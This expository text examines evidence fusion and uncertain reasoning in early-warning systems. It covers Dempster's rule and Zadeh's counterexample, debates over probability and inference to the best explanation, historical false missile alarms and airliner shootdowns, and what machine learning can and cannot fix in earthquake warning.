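Belief functions are useful in a command post only if those from several sensors can be combined. Dempster's rule combines two sensors by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. Each product goes to the overlap between the two sets to which the masses were assigned. If the sets don't overlap, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so that they add up to 1.

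The rule works well when two independent devices of the kind described above both report "hostile". The chance that both reports mean nothing is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the belief in "hostile" rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

Zadeh published a much less comfortable case in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. He wrote about two doctors and three diseases, but two sensors will serve. They are observing one object, which must be an airliner (A), a fighter (B) or a cruise missile (C). One sensor gives A 0.99 and C 0.01. The other gives B 0.99 and C 0.01. The products are:

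- A and B: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, conflict
- A and C: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, conflict
- C and B: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, conflict
- C and C: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, agreement on C

The conflict adds up to 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001. The combined belief in a cruise missile is therefore 1, which means certainty, even though a cruise missile was very unlikely according to both sensors.

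*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) generalises the example and finds that any positive values for C, however small, give the same certainty. If each sensor gave the cruise missile a one-in-a-million chance, the rule would still assign it a belief of 1.

Maskell (2008), in *A Bayesian approach to fusing uncertain, imprecise and conflicting information*, points out that a simple Bayesian calculation produces the same result. This happens because the first sensor gives a fighter zero probability and the second gives an airliner zero probability. If both exclusions are justified, only a cruise missile remains, and Maskell accepts that the answer is then correct. Few sensors are reliable enough to rule out a possibility completely. If each sensor gave the aircraft it had excluded a probability of 0.001 instead of 0, and lowered that of its most probable aircraft by the same amount, the combined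 probability of a cruise missile would fall from 100 to about 5 per cent.

### Discounting and extra hypotheses

A designer can discount a source that is not fully reliable by reducing all its masses by a fixed proportion and moving the difference to "any of the three". Rolf Haenni, who defended Dempster's rule in 2005, discounted both sources by 20 per cent. Each sensor's 0.99 becomes 0.792, its 0.01 becomes 0.008, and the remaining 0.2 goes to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives A and B a belief of 0.44 each and C less than 0.01, with 0.11 left uncommitted.

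*DSmT*, a paper by supporters of a rival rule, questions where the 20 per cent came from and adds that two sources can conflict without being unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, from the same school, accepts discounting when somebody already knows how reliable the sources are, but not as a repair after an absurd answer. It is fair to expect any designer to meet this condition, but the exact figure matters less than the objection suggests. With a discount of only 1 per cent, the belief in C is still below 0.02, although the uncommitted mass falls from 0.11 to 0.005.

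Maskell instead adds the hypothesis that a source has made an error. He assumes that a source in error tells us nothing, so that its probabilities are equal for all three diagnoses. The result depends on how likely an error seemed beforehand:

| Chance that a source is in error | Probability of C after combination |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 3 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 per cent |
| 3 in 10,000 | 34 per cent |
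| 1 in 10,000 | 60 per cent |

C is the most probable answer only if fewer than about 3 sources in 10,000 are wrong. Most real sensors are wrong more often than that, so a designer would conclude that one of the two sensors has failed, without knowing which.

The true explanation may also be missing from the list. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes Smets's proposal to treat the list as open and leave the conflict in the result. A mass of 0.9999 then stands for "none of the listed explanations", and C keeps its 0.0001. An operator would see a warning where Dempster's rule shows a cruise missile, but could not tell from it whether the list lacks a drone, one sensor is broken, or the two are observing different objects. The conflict also cannot shrink as further reports arrive, because Smets's version of the rule never returns mass from "none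 of these" to a listed explanation.

Another option is to change how the two reports are combined. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a guide to a statistics package, follows Haenni's view that the fault lies in the modelling, and notes that each expert ignored one disease entirely. It combines the diagnoses with "or" instead of "and", which requires only that at least one expert be right. In the sensor version, A and B each get a plausibility of 0.99 and C gets 0.02. This result is sensible when two sensors contradict each other, but when they partly agree, the method discards useful information, because the combined report is always at least as imprecise as either original.

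None of these replies detects a missing explanation when the sensors agree. If the object is a drone, which is not on the list, and both sensors give 0.99 to A (an airliner) and 0.01 to C, the conflict is only about 0.02 and Dempster's rule makes an airliner almost certain. Low conflict therefore does not show that the list is complete, even though conflict can show that something is wrong.

### Whether probability is enough

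Zadeh's example belongs to a dispute among AI researchers in the 1980s. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and challenged his opponents to name anything their methods could do that probability could not do better. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, called the alternatives "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He thought their inventors had mistaken probabilities for frequencies. If a probability is a measure of belief given some evidence, one can assign it to an event that has never happened.

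One of Cheeseman's examples concerns a medical program. An expert agreed that three observations made a streptococcus infection 70 per cent probable, but objected to the consequence that its absence was 30 per cent probable, because he saw the observations as evidence only for the infection. His objection seems to support belief functions, which can give 0.7 to a statement and nothing to its opposite. Cheeseman answers that this argument works only if one ignores the prior probability. Leaving it out had misrepresented the situation to the expert, so his unease was unsurprising. If the infection had a probability of 1 per cent before the observations, they lowered the probability of its absence from 99 to 30 per cent, which clearly makes them evidence for the infection.

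A proof by the physicist Richard Cox supports his position. It starts from a few requirements for any numerical measure of plausibility and concludes that the measure must follow the rules of probability. Dubois and Prade reply that one of these requirements assumes the point in dispute. Cox requires that the number for a statement fix the number for its opposite, whereas belief functions and possibility theory are designed to allow an officer to have no belief in either. Someone who accepts Cox's requirement should accept his conclusion, but the proof gives no reason to accept the requirement.

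In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh argued that probability theory is not expressive enough, especially for fuzzy events such as "a fast aircraft will arrive" and fuzzy probabilities such as "quite likely". Cheeseman would describe "fast" by a probability distribution over its possible meanings. Dubois and Prade accept that description and show that it produces a fuzzy set whenever the possible meanings are nested, as "above 600", "above 700" and "above 800" are, so the two sides were closer on vagueness than their tone suggested.

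They disagreed more deeply about ignorance. Cheeseman answers as Bayesians do about the tested and the untested coin. An observer can hold the same probability in both cases and still expect further evidence to move one figure much more than the other. Cheeseman would express this by a spread around each probability. He says the single number is enough for her decision if she can get no more evidence, but that she also needs the spread if she can get more.

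This answers the objection that probability cannot distinguish ignorance from chance, but only if one keeps the whole distribution and has a list of the possible states. Cheeseman says that no theory can offer anything useful for an undefined problem. Dubois and Prade respond that AI tries to deal with partly undefined problems, because human experts can cope with them.

Later work has brought the Bayesian approach and its rivals closer together. Maskell accepts that a simple Bayesian treatment fails with conflicting information, but shows that a richer Bayesian model can reproduce the useful behaviour of the rival theories. He regards those theories as approximations that may be worth using when computing time is short. A designer can therefore probably represent all three defects with probability alone, but has to include the alternative meanings, the possible sensor errors and a place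 for unlisted explanations in the model. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) compares probability, belief functions and possibility measures with a fourth approach based on lower and upper probabilities, which it especially emphasises.

### Three tracks with a score of 0.6

The choice of theory matters little if the program reduces its result to one number per track before anyone sees it. For example, a screen might show three tracks, each with a threat score of 0.6.

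The radar has measured the path of track 1 exactly, and the aircraft's identity is known. The path is a borderline case of "approaching the base", with a membership grade of 0.6. A second radar would measure the same path, so the grade would stay at 0.6. The grade will change when the commander decides how close a path must come to count as approaching.

Track 2 resembles 1,000 earlier tracks, of which 600 were hostile. A transponder check would help here. With the figures above for strike aircraft and airliners, silence would raise the probability that the track is hostile from 60 to almost 97 per cent, and an answer would lower it to about 7 per cent.

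Track 3 has hardly any evidence. The program has put a mass of 0.2 on "hostile" and 0.8 on "hostile or not hostile". In Smets's transferable belief model, a person can hold beliefs in this form but must convert them to probabilities to make a decision. The usual method divides the uncommitted mass equally between the two possibilities, so "hostile" gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Before the conversion, "hostile" had a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 1. The remedy is to find the missing evidence, perhaps a flight plan or a neighbouring station's report.

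| Track | Source of the 0.6 | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Borderline case of "approaching" | A decision about distance |
| 2 | 600 of 1,000 similar tracks were hostile | A transponder check |
| 3 | Mass of 0.2 on "hostile", 0.8 uncommitted | The missing flight plan or report |

A commander with one patrol aircraft might send it to any of the three tracks, since the scores are equal, but sending it to track 1 would provide no useful information. She might also add up the scores and expect 1.8 hostile aircraft, although only the score for track 2 measures how often such tracks turn out to be hostile.

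Although Cheeseman was confident in probability, he did not think the number alone was enough. He wrote that a computed probability summarises the evidence for convenience in making decisions but contains no information about where it came from. He therefore wanted a reasoning system to record the information behind each probability so that it could revise the figure when new evidence required it.

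## Why a plausible conclusion can be false

An officer can use a record of the evidence behind a probability to check how a program reached its conclusion. But the conclusion may fit everything in the record and still be false. A conclusion is plausible to a person if the evidence is roughly what she would expect if it were true, and nothing else she believes rules it out.

Several incompatible conclusions can explain the same data. Five bright infrared spots over an American missile field could come from a small attack, an unauthorised launch, or sunlight on high clouds. The probabilities of these explanations cannot add up to more than 1, so at most one of them can be more likely than not, however well they all fit. To judge how likely an attack is, an officer also needs to consider what else would explain the spots and how often each cause occurs.

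### An explanation that nobody listed

Doctors, detectives and scientists often conclude that the best explanation they have for their evidence is the true one. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that people can choose only among explanations that somebody has thought of, and that all of these may be false. He and his co-authors restated the point in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997). They argue that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, people would need a further reason to believe the best one on their own list.

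Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, divides the objection into two premises. The first is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of, but cannot tell from the ranking how probable the top theory is. The second is that they have no reason to think the true theory is among those they have ranked. If both hold, believing the top theory is like believing that Jones will win the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain.

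The first of Lipton's two main replies is that a scientist does not need a complete list of possible theories if she compares a theory with its denial, because one of the two must be true. An officer can likewise compare "this is a missile attack" with "this is not a missile attack" without listing everything else that could cause an alarm.

His other reply is that scientists rank new theories using background theories, such as those about how an instrument works, and cannot rank reliably unless most of these are close to the truth. Every background theory was once a new theory that somebody had to think of and rank. Scientists who rank reliably must therefore be fairly good at thinking of true theories, so the two premises cannot both be true.

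In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén (2017) argues that the most influential defences of the usual form of inference to the best explanation do not weaken van Fraassen's objection, and that supporters of the inference should revise it. In *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, Elliott (2021) notes that Lipton himself later settled on a cautious definition of the best explanation as the one most likely to be true. The most likely explanation on a list can still be unlikely. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) would allow the inference only to someone who already has particular justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually means late in an inquiry.

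Lipton's replies are more useful to a scientific community than to a warning crew. He accepts that scientists sometimes fail to think of anything close to the truth, and this may happen in the one case a crew has to decide. The crew can compare "attack" with "no attack" only if it knows how often such a signal occurs without an attack, which depends partly on causes that perhaps nobody has listed. A command post would rarely meet Davey's condition, because the whole inquiry lasts a few minutes.

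### The moon over Norway

In the late 1950s the United States planned three large radar sites to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. They were to give at least 15 minutes' warning, and the first was to be at Thule in Greenland, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. On 5 October 1960 the Thule radar signalled a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the radar had indicated dozens of missiles but was detecting the moon as it rose over Norway.

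A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, which for the moon is about two and a half seconds. If the radar sends more pulses during that time, its computer can match the echo to one of them instead. The moon, almost 400,000 kilometres away, then appears to be only a few thousand kilometres away.

A figure of 99.9 per cent can result from a correct calculation based on an incomplete list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is under way in one of every million checks and always produces strong echoes. The only other cause on the list is electrical noise, which produces such echoes once in a billion checks. The probability of an attack, given the echoes, is then:

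0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.000000001) = 99.9 per cent

If the moon also produces such echoes once in 10,000 checks, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, reads the objection as assuming that the truth is always more likely to lie outside the list than on it. A warning crew can go badly wrong under a much weaker assumption. In this example, an unlisted cause that occurs once in a million checks reduces the probability from 99.9 per cent to 50 per cent.

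Bläsius and Siekmann report that the crew judged the alarm false because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. This supports Lipton's point about denials, since the crew could reject an attack without having thought of the moon, but they needed evidence from outside the radar system. If Khrushchev had been in Moscow, the same echoes would have been harder to dismiss.

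Designers can add the moon to the list once they know about the problem, but they cannot show that the list is then complete. Nineteen years later, another American radar reported a falling rocket body as a missile. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, concluded that false launch reports could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

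### Convincing details

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single and outspoken, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked people whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller.

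This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two statements A and B:

probability of A and B = probability of A × probability of B if A is true

The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The second factor is never more than 1, so A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of judging them more probable the conjunction fallacy.

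Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion of Poland was only one possible reason for a break. The invasion made the break easier to imagine because it supplied a cause.

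Critics have argued that people may take "bank teller" in the question about Linda to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", or "probable" to mean "believable". Wording does affect the error, which became much less common when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description. However, each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so a contrast between the two versions cannot explain their answers.

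Suppose that, after an alarm, an officer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack. A colleague suggests that the adversary is attacking under cover of a military exercise to prevent the deployment of new missiles. If half of all attacks in this situation would use the exercise as cover, and 40 per cent of those would have this motive, the probability of the whole story is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. The officer may still find the story more convincing than the simple claim that the adversary is attacking, because it explains why the adversary would attack now.

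A detailed harmless explanation is also less probable than a general one. For example, "sunlight is reflecting off high clouds over Montana" is less probable than "something other than a missile caused the signal". To decide whether an alarm is real, the officer should compare the probability of any kind of attack with that of any kind of false alarm, rather than choose between the two stories her staff have worked out best.

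The rule applies only to details that people add to a hypothesis. An observed detail, such as bombers leaving their bases, is evidence and may make an attack more probable. The rule also does not refute inference to the best explanation. Van Fraassen pointed out that an explanatory theory cannot be more credible than a weaker theory that it implies. According to *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, a philosophical paper on his critique, this point alone does not challenge the inference. People looking for the best explanation compare rival hypotheses, and "bank teller" is not a rival of "feminist bank teller".

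### Several alarms with one cause

On 3 June 1980 the main American warning centres all received notice of a Soviet attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. The messages all came from NORAD's communications system, where a faulty chip was inserting numbers, so an officer who telephoned another command post to check could have learned that it had the same false warning. Engineers call this a common-cause error, in which one fault misleads several sensors or checks at once.

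The crews had a clue that something was wrong. Their screens showed 2 missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*. If the chip had happened to produce steady or slowly rising numbers, the warning would have looked much more like a real attack.

The effect of a common cause can be surprisingly large. Suppose that two sensors always detect an attack, that each also gives a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 checks, and that the prior probability of an attack is one in a million. A single alarm raises that probability to only about 1 per cent. If the sensors' errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in only 1 of 100 million checks (10,000 × 10,000). Now suppose instead that a shared computer has a fault that triggers both alarms in 1 of 100,000 checks. A billion checks would then produce the following results:

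| | Correct double alarms | False double alarms | Probability of attack after a double alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 1,000 | 10 | 99 per cent |
| With the common fault | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 9 per cent |

Each sensor gives nine or ten false alarms of its own for every one that the common fault causes. Someone who tested the sensors separately would therefore hardly notice the fault. With one check an hour, the fault would occur about once every eleven years, so many officers would never see it.

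Adding a third sensor that uses the same computer makes almost no difference, because the fault would trigger that sensor too. The probability of an attack would stay at about 9 per cent even if ten such sensors agreed. A third sensor with its own computer is far more useful. If it has the same false-alarm rate and also reports an attack, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent. If it detects 99 per cent of attacks but reports nothing, the probability falls below 1 in 1,000.

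NORAD's alarm of 9 November 1979 shows the value of a separate source. A simulated attack had entered NORAD's computers. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their planes and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Six minutes later, satellite data, which the simulation did not affect, had failed to confirm any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. Investigators never reproduced how the simulated data had reached the warning centres.

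President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a telephone call at night about a false warning. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates it to that same November alarm, though the date is uncertain. In an account that appears in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), Robert Gates, later defence secretary, writes that Brzezinski's military assistant called a second time to report 2,200 missiles and an all-out attack. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. If the first two calls relied on the same computers, the second added no independent evidence, even if it sounded like confirmation. The third call did add independent evidence because it drew on other warning systems.

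NORAD tried to remove the causes it had found. GAO reports that it built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers no longer ran simulations on the live warning system. It also stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings, in which a stray number could look like a missile count, and gave its own command post a display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

According to Time magazine, Defence Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a 1980 memo to President Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce "ambiguous or misleading indications". He also assured Carter that nobody would take an irreversible step on the basis of ambiguous computer information. That assurance depends on people's ability to recognise the ambiguity, but the information may not look ambiguous when every screen shows the same attack.

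### The airliner that seemed to descend

An officer who expects an attack may reasonably start with a higher prior. But if her expectation also affects what she reads on the screen, it counts twice, once in the prior and again in what she believes is new evidence.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July.

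Early in the flight, an operator briefly saw an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. His device picked up replies from a small area that he had to move by hand, and he had left that area near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The air-defence coordinator had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* partly attributes this to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

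The ship's computers recorded what its sensors measured, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew reported at the time or remembered afterwards:

| | Recorded data | Reports and recollections of crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a type that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too | Also a military signal linked to F-14s |
| Altitude shortly before firing | More than 12,000 feet and climbing | Descending, in several accounts to about 7,800 feet |
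| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 or 450 knots in some accounts |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the captain thought an F-14 and an airliner equally likely, and that an attacking F-14 was ten times as likely to descend towards the ship as an airliner that had just taken off. A report of a descent would raise the probability of an F-14 from 50 to 91 per cent. If the airliner was ten times as likely to climb as the F-14, a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have lowered the probability from 50 to 9 per cent.

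The main source of the descent reports was a petty officer who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to match what he expects. Three others supported his account, but it was not clear whether they had reached it independently. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people who gave them.

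The crew also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. The ship had sent repeated warnings on a military and a civilian distress frequency. But investigators thought the airline pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one, because he was busy with the climb and two control centres. If so, an airliner would have been as silent as a fighter, so the lack of a reply was hardly evidence for either.

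The altitude error has other possible explanations besides expectation. The investigators thought the petty officer might have called out distances that others understood as altitudes, or confused the two on his display. They also found that 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, so some crew members may have remembered a real number from the wrong moment. *The Vicennes incident*, a later study, considers whether the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft. The official timeline offers some support for this. The airliner had first carried the number 4474, and two minutes before the ship fired, that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed crew members remembered. But the investigation ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft carry the same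 number on the data link at the same time.

The error could have begun with a misread number, and a strong expectation could then have kept experienced people from questioning an airliner's apparent sudden dive. Someone did call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

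The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it determined the captain's decision, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered and could still have attacked from its true altitude. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and he was directing a gun battle for most of that time.

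### The airliner from the wrong direction

An Iranian crew shot down Ukrainian flight PS752 on 8 January 2020 after their equipment gave a false reading that matched what they expected. The airliner was climbing out of Tehran with 176 people on board. Iranian forces were bracing for an American counter-strike, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*.

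According to the Iranian aviation authority's report, summarised by Janes (2020), the crew had moved their missile system and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by the Canadian government's Forensic Team, uses a figure of 105 degrees. It concludes that the airliner, coming from the airport to the south-east, would have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

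The false bearing made an attack more plausible, but other information should have counted against one. Missile experts told the Forensic Team that the misalignment should not have affected how the operator saw the aircraft's speed or climb. An airliner gaining height after take-off behaves differently from an incoming cruise missile. The experts thought the operator may have fixated on targets in the sector he had orders to watch and neglected such differences. This interpretation is reasonable but not established, because it depends on what he saw and thought in the minutes before he fired.

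He may also have lacked an important fact. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian analysis, notes that a military coordination centre had flight information for PS752, but that Iran has not shown whether anyone passed it to the missile crew. Iran's final report lists faulty communication with that centre among the errors, along with the misalignment and a breach of firing procedure. The crew's expectation of an attack therefore explains only part of what happened.

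### Only five missiles

Petrov's reasoning in September 1983 was also merely plausible. He expected the United States to begin a war with a massive strike, so he took a report of only five missiles for a false alarm. But five missiles could also have meant an unauthorised launch from one base, a small strike on Soviet command centres, or the start of a larger attack. Like the crew in 1960, he reached the right conclusion without knowing what had caused the signal.

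One success is weak evidence that this way of reasoning is reliable. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right in 1960, in 1979, on both days in June 1980 and in 1983, but he would also have dismissed a real attack. Because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, the historical record cannot show whether Petrov's judgement was more reliable than this rule, or how often either would miss an attack.

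Petrov's conclusion had some support apart from his theory of American strategy, because false alarms were known to happen and nobody had ever launched a nuclear missile attack. But that argument applies equally to an alarm showing five missiles and one showing five hundred, and it would have been just as persuasive at the start of a real nuclear war.

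## What machine learning can and cannot remove

Neither an officer nor a program can learn from past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. Machine learning works best where an event happens often and people soon find out whether the program was right. Earthquakes meet both conditions, so they give a fair picture of what machine learning can achieve.

### Gains from more examples

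A program trained on many examples can estimate likelihoods, such as how probable a reading is if a missile has taken off, more accurately than an engineer working from a few. In earthquake monitoring, for example, analysts used to mark by eye when an earthquake's fast, weak waves and the slower, stronger ones that follow each reached a seismometer. Zhu and Beroza (2018), in *PhaseNet*, trained a neural network (a program whose many adjustable numbers are set by training) on more than 700,000 of these marked recordings from northern California. On recordings kept back for testing, it found the arrival times much more accurately than earlier automatic methods.

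Programs can also combine more sources than a person could follow. Boone and Rodriguez (2026) report in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* that Google's alerts reach Android phones even in countries without their own warning system, such as Venezuela. The phones also serve as the sensors, using their built-in motion detectors. Allen, Barski and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, three of which were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third.

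When a reading is missing, a program can estimate it from the others. This keeps the calculation going but adds no new evidence about the present event, and a poor estimate can do harm. On 18 August 2025, Japan's warning system briefly rated an earthquake of magnitude 4.6 at 6.4. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025), some seabed instruments had gone beyond their set range, and the software filled the gap by repeating the last acceleration for several seconds. It then calculated how far the ground had moved:

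displacement = ½ × acceleration × time²

Real ground swings back and forth, but a constant acceleration moves its calculated position further and further in one direction. An invented acceleration of 10 centimetres per second squared gives a calculated movement of 45 centimetres after three seconds and 180 after six.

Missile warning could benefit in similar ways because an AI model can recognise patterns faster, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes.

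### Earthquake warning in Japan

Japan has sent earthquake warnings to the public since 2007. AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) explains that the system detects the first waves and uses them to estimate the earthquake's location and strength and where the ground will shake hard. It relies largely on formulas that seismologists have fitted to past earthquakes, so its record does not show what neural networks can do. But the conditions suit any method that learns from experience. From October 2007 to March 2024, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued forecasts for 17,485 earthquakes, about three a day, and public warnings for 298. Within minutes of each earthquake, instruments show how strong the shaking was.

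Japan's intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each divided into lower and upper. A public warning goes out if the system predicts at least 5-lower, or strong slow shaking of the kind that sways tall buildings. The agency's figures for June and July 2026 include every warning and every earthquake that should have had one:

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Predicted intensity | Observed intensity | Seconds from detection to warning |
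|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June, Ibaraki | 5.5 | 5-lower | 5-lower | 10.2 |
| 25 June, off Iwate | 7.2 | 5-lower | 6-upper | 4.7 |
| 26 June, Yamanashi | 5.6 | 5-lower | 6-lower | 6.6 |
| 28 June, off Iwate | 6.1 | 4 | 5-lower | no warning |
| 1 July, Miyazaki | 5.1 | 5-lower | 4 | 6.9 |
| 28 July, Kumamoto, 16:27 | 7.1 | 6-upper | 7 | 3.8 |
| 28 July, Kumamoto, 17:08 | 6.1 | 5-upper | 5-lower | 4.2 |
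| 28 July, Kumamoto, 19:03 | 4.2 | 4 | 5-lower | no warning |
| 29 July, Kumamoto | 5.8 | 5-lower | 5-lower | 5.7 |

Six of the eight earthquakes that reached intensity 5-lower had a warning, and six of the seven warnings were correct. Seven of the nine predictions were within one level of the observed intensity. These are good results for predictions made in a few seconds, but two months is too short to establish an error rate.

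Early estimates are often wrong because the earthquake is still going on. In the agency's record of the largest Kumamoto earthquake, the report 4.4 seconds after detection gave a magnitude of 5.0. The final figure, 7.1, corresponds to about 1,400 times as much energy. Early estimates can also be too high. On 24 August 2026, a private institute in Chengdu issued a magnitude 7.7 alert five seconds after an earthquake in Sichuan began. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), its estimate fell to 6.4 one second later and to 3.7 a second after that, while the official magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two seconds would have prevented the false alarm, but the same delay might matter in a severe earthquake.

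The Japanese system made a much larger mistake on 16 October 2026, when it warned northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. The actual earthquake, near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, had a magnitude of 6.9, and the strongest shaking in Japan was level 1. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had cancelled a warning issued to the public, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

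More data made the estimate worse. UDN's *日本地震速報誤判9.9強震 手機警報大響、新幹線急停* reports that the first calculations gave a magnitude between 6 and 7, and that the figure jumped to 9.9 as further readings came in. By then the program had placed the earthquake far east of Kamchatka, and it applied a formula meant for earthquakes in Japan to readings from stations about 1,800 kilometres from that point. It then moved the estimated source to the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan, but still used the magnitude of 9.9 to predict the shaking.

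Engineers had already written a safeguard against this. In July 2020 the system had placed an earthquake near the island of Torishima about 450 kilometres too close to the mainland and estimated its magnitude at 7.2 instead of 5.8, as the Asahi Shimbun reported at the time. The agency then excluded readings from stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source. Jiji Press' *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* reports that this setting disappeared in a system update in 2022. A second safeguard, from 2023, should have made the program use the same location to estimate magnitude and shaking, but its Japanese report says that programmers had not fully implemented it.

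These were programming mistakes, which do not prove that automated inference has a limit. The agency has corrected them, according to Kyodo News' *Japan's false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues*. The agency could do so within about a month because it knew the true magnitude, had a complete record of the calculation and could compare this earthquake with thousands of others.

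### An argument for a limit

The same kind of correction may be impossible in advance of a new kind of crisis. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What a trained program reports about an event depends only on the present inputs, the training data and the assumptions in its design.
2. In a new kind of crisis, the present inputs and the training data are compatible with several states of the world.
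3. Therefore the assumptions decide which of those states the program reports.

"Assumptions" here include the choice of features, the form of the rule, the prior and even the random numbers used to start training. This broad meaning makes the first premise almost true by definition, because anything else that affected the output would count as an input.

Suppose every missile plume in the training data was bright and lasted more than a minute, and every reflection was dim and lasted a few seconds. One program learns to raise the alarm for bright signals and another for long ones. Both classify every past case correctly. If a bright signal then lasts ten seconds, only the first program raises the alarm. Another million examples of the same two kinds would not show which program is right, but a single bright, brief reflection in the training data would have exposed the first program's mistake.

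D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting numbers. The classifiers did almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on altered images, such as those with changed contrast. The designers could not have used the ordinary test to decide which classifier to choose.

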